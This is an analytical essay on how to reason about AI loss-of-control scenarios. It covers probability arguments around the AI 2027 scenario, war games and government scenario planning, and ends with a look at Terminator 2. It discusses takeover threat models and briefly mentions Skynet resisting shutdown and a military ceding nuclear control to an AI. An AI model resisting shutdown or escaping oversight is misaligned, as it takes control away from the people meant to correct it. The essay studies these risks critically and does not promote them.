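Showing that one plot is unlikely also does little to show that people will keep control of AI. Suppose there are twenty ways to lose control, each with a 1% chance, and at most one can happen. The total chance is 20%, and proving that one of them is impossible only lowers it to 19%. A sceptic would do better to question a step that all of them need, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they doubt that AI will get far ahead of people.

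Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge a plan by imagining scenarios tend to overestimate its chance of success, because success follows from a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. For this reason, a company's plan for keeping control of its AI can look safer than it is. The risk depends heavily on whether the plan's precautions back each other up. If ten precautions fail independently and each has a 97% chance of working, a plan that needs all ten has about a 26% chance of failing, while a plan that needs only one is almost certain to work.

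Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued against it by multiplying probabilities. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he supposes that the darker ending of *AI 2027* requires eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that he is much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

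Marcus assumes independence for simplicity, but nearly all of his result comes from that assumption. An AI that was excellent at AI research would make several of the later developments more likely. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 2,560. That is still small, but ten million times higher than Marcus's figure. Even a correct figure for this story would leave out every other way people could lose control.

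Marcus also argues that if any step comes late, the whole timeline moves back. This is a good objection to the dates, but the disaster could still happen later. Marcus doesn't dismiss the danger, and says that people are not sufficiently prepared for superhuman AI.

### What scenarios are good for

A scenario is a detailed account of how the future might go, written to help people think or plan. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but consider them highly misleading when used as the main way to judge how likely it is.

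In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, recommends testing a policy proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep deciding what happens next, and whether any government or company is failing to do something that would obviously benefit it. An abstract argument can skip these questions. In one of the group's own stories, the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to develop this technology earlier in the story, and changed its policy priorities to match.

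People can also rehearse decisions in war games. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes some that his team played while writing *AI 2027*. In one, somebody suggested using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors for people. This made a treaty easier to enforce, since each side could question the other's leaders every day. But the president also used the detectors to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The game gave the team a new question to investigate, though it doesn't show that such detectors are possible.

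Kokotajlo thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to describe reality correctly. His team was trying to, and more than a hundred people commented on a draft of its scenario, but he still calls the probability of exactly this scenario "extremely small". In their announcement, he and his co-author Eli Lifland hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality". That is a reasonable hope but a loose standard, because a reader can find some resemblance between almost any two histories. The scenario's dated predictions are easier to check.

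Critics think readers come away more convinced than they should be. Marcus says the scenario persuades through narrative technique when it should persuade through forecasting. Saffron Huang, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, complains in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the scenario's specific narrative and its authors' credentials create an illusion, especially for people who haven't thought much about AI. AI Futures Project acknowledges that working out a story in detail can also make its writers overconfident, and that readers can't easily tell which details matter. For example, *AI 2027* has J. D. Vance win the 2028 presidential election because the story needed a president, but its argument doesn't depend on his winning.

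A single story also has no good way to allow for surprises. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, predicts that the scenario will look too fast in hindsight because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. If fifty unrelated events could delay AI and each has a 2% chance of happening, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will happen, but an author who picked one for the story would almost certainly pick the wrong one.

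Writing several scenarios reduces this problem. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures to complement forecasting. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios. In one, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual work and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

The office deliberately gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so including Take-Off among the five doesn't mean that it puts the chance of Take-Off at one in five. For the first edition, it started with 32 combinations of uncertain factors, cut the implausible ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. Officials don't need probabilities to judge a policy that would help in all five futures. But if a policy would help in Take-Off and do harm in the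 other four, they can't decide whether to adopt it without some idea of how likely Take-Off is.

Science fiction is less suited to this kind of testing. The essay in SFRA Review describes the usual defence of the genre and then challenges it. It raises the possibility that science fiction is sometimes an especially bad place to reason about AI, because writers keep returning to machines that feel and rebel, and have paid little attention to how machine learning works. A story about a robot uprising doesn't help readers notice a system that treats some applicants unfairly, because that unfairness involves no rebellion.

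### Two questions to ask of any story

Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* suggests interrupting a confident forecast to ask, "Where did that specific detail come from?" For a story, this means asking which steps the author needed to make the plot work, and which have support from arguments or evidence outside fiction.

The story of *Terminator 2* depends on Skynet becoming self-aware at a particular moment, which starts the war, and on people being able to fight back for decades. Neither has much support outside the film. The military's decision to hand over its missiles also serves the plot, but it is worth taking seriously because people under pressure from a rival do give up slow human checks. Skynet's resistance to shutdown has partial support, from an argument that holds only under certain assumptions and from tests with mixed results.

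Finally, we can check whether the danger remains without the unsupported steps. If Skynet never became self-aware and no survivors fought it, the film would lose most of its plot, but the country would still have given control of its nuclear weapons to a computer that its operators might be unable to stop.
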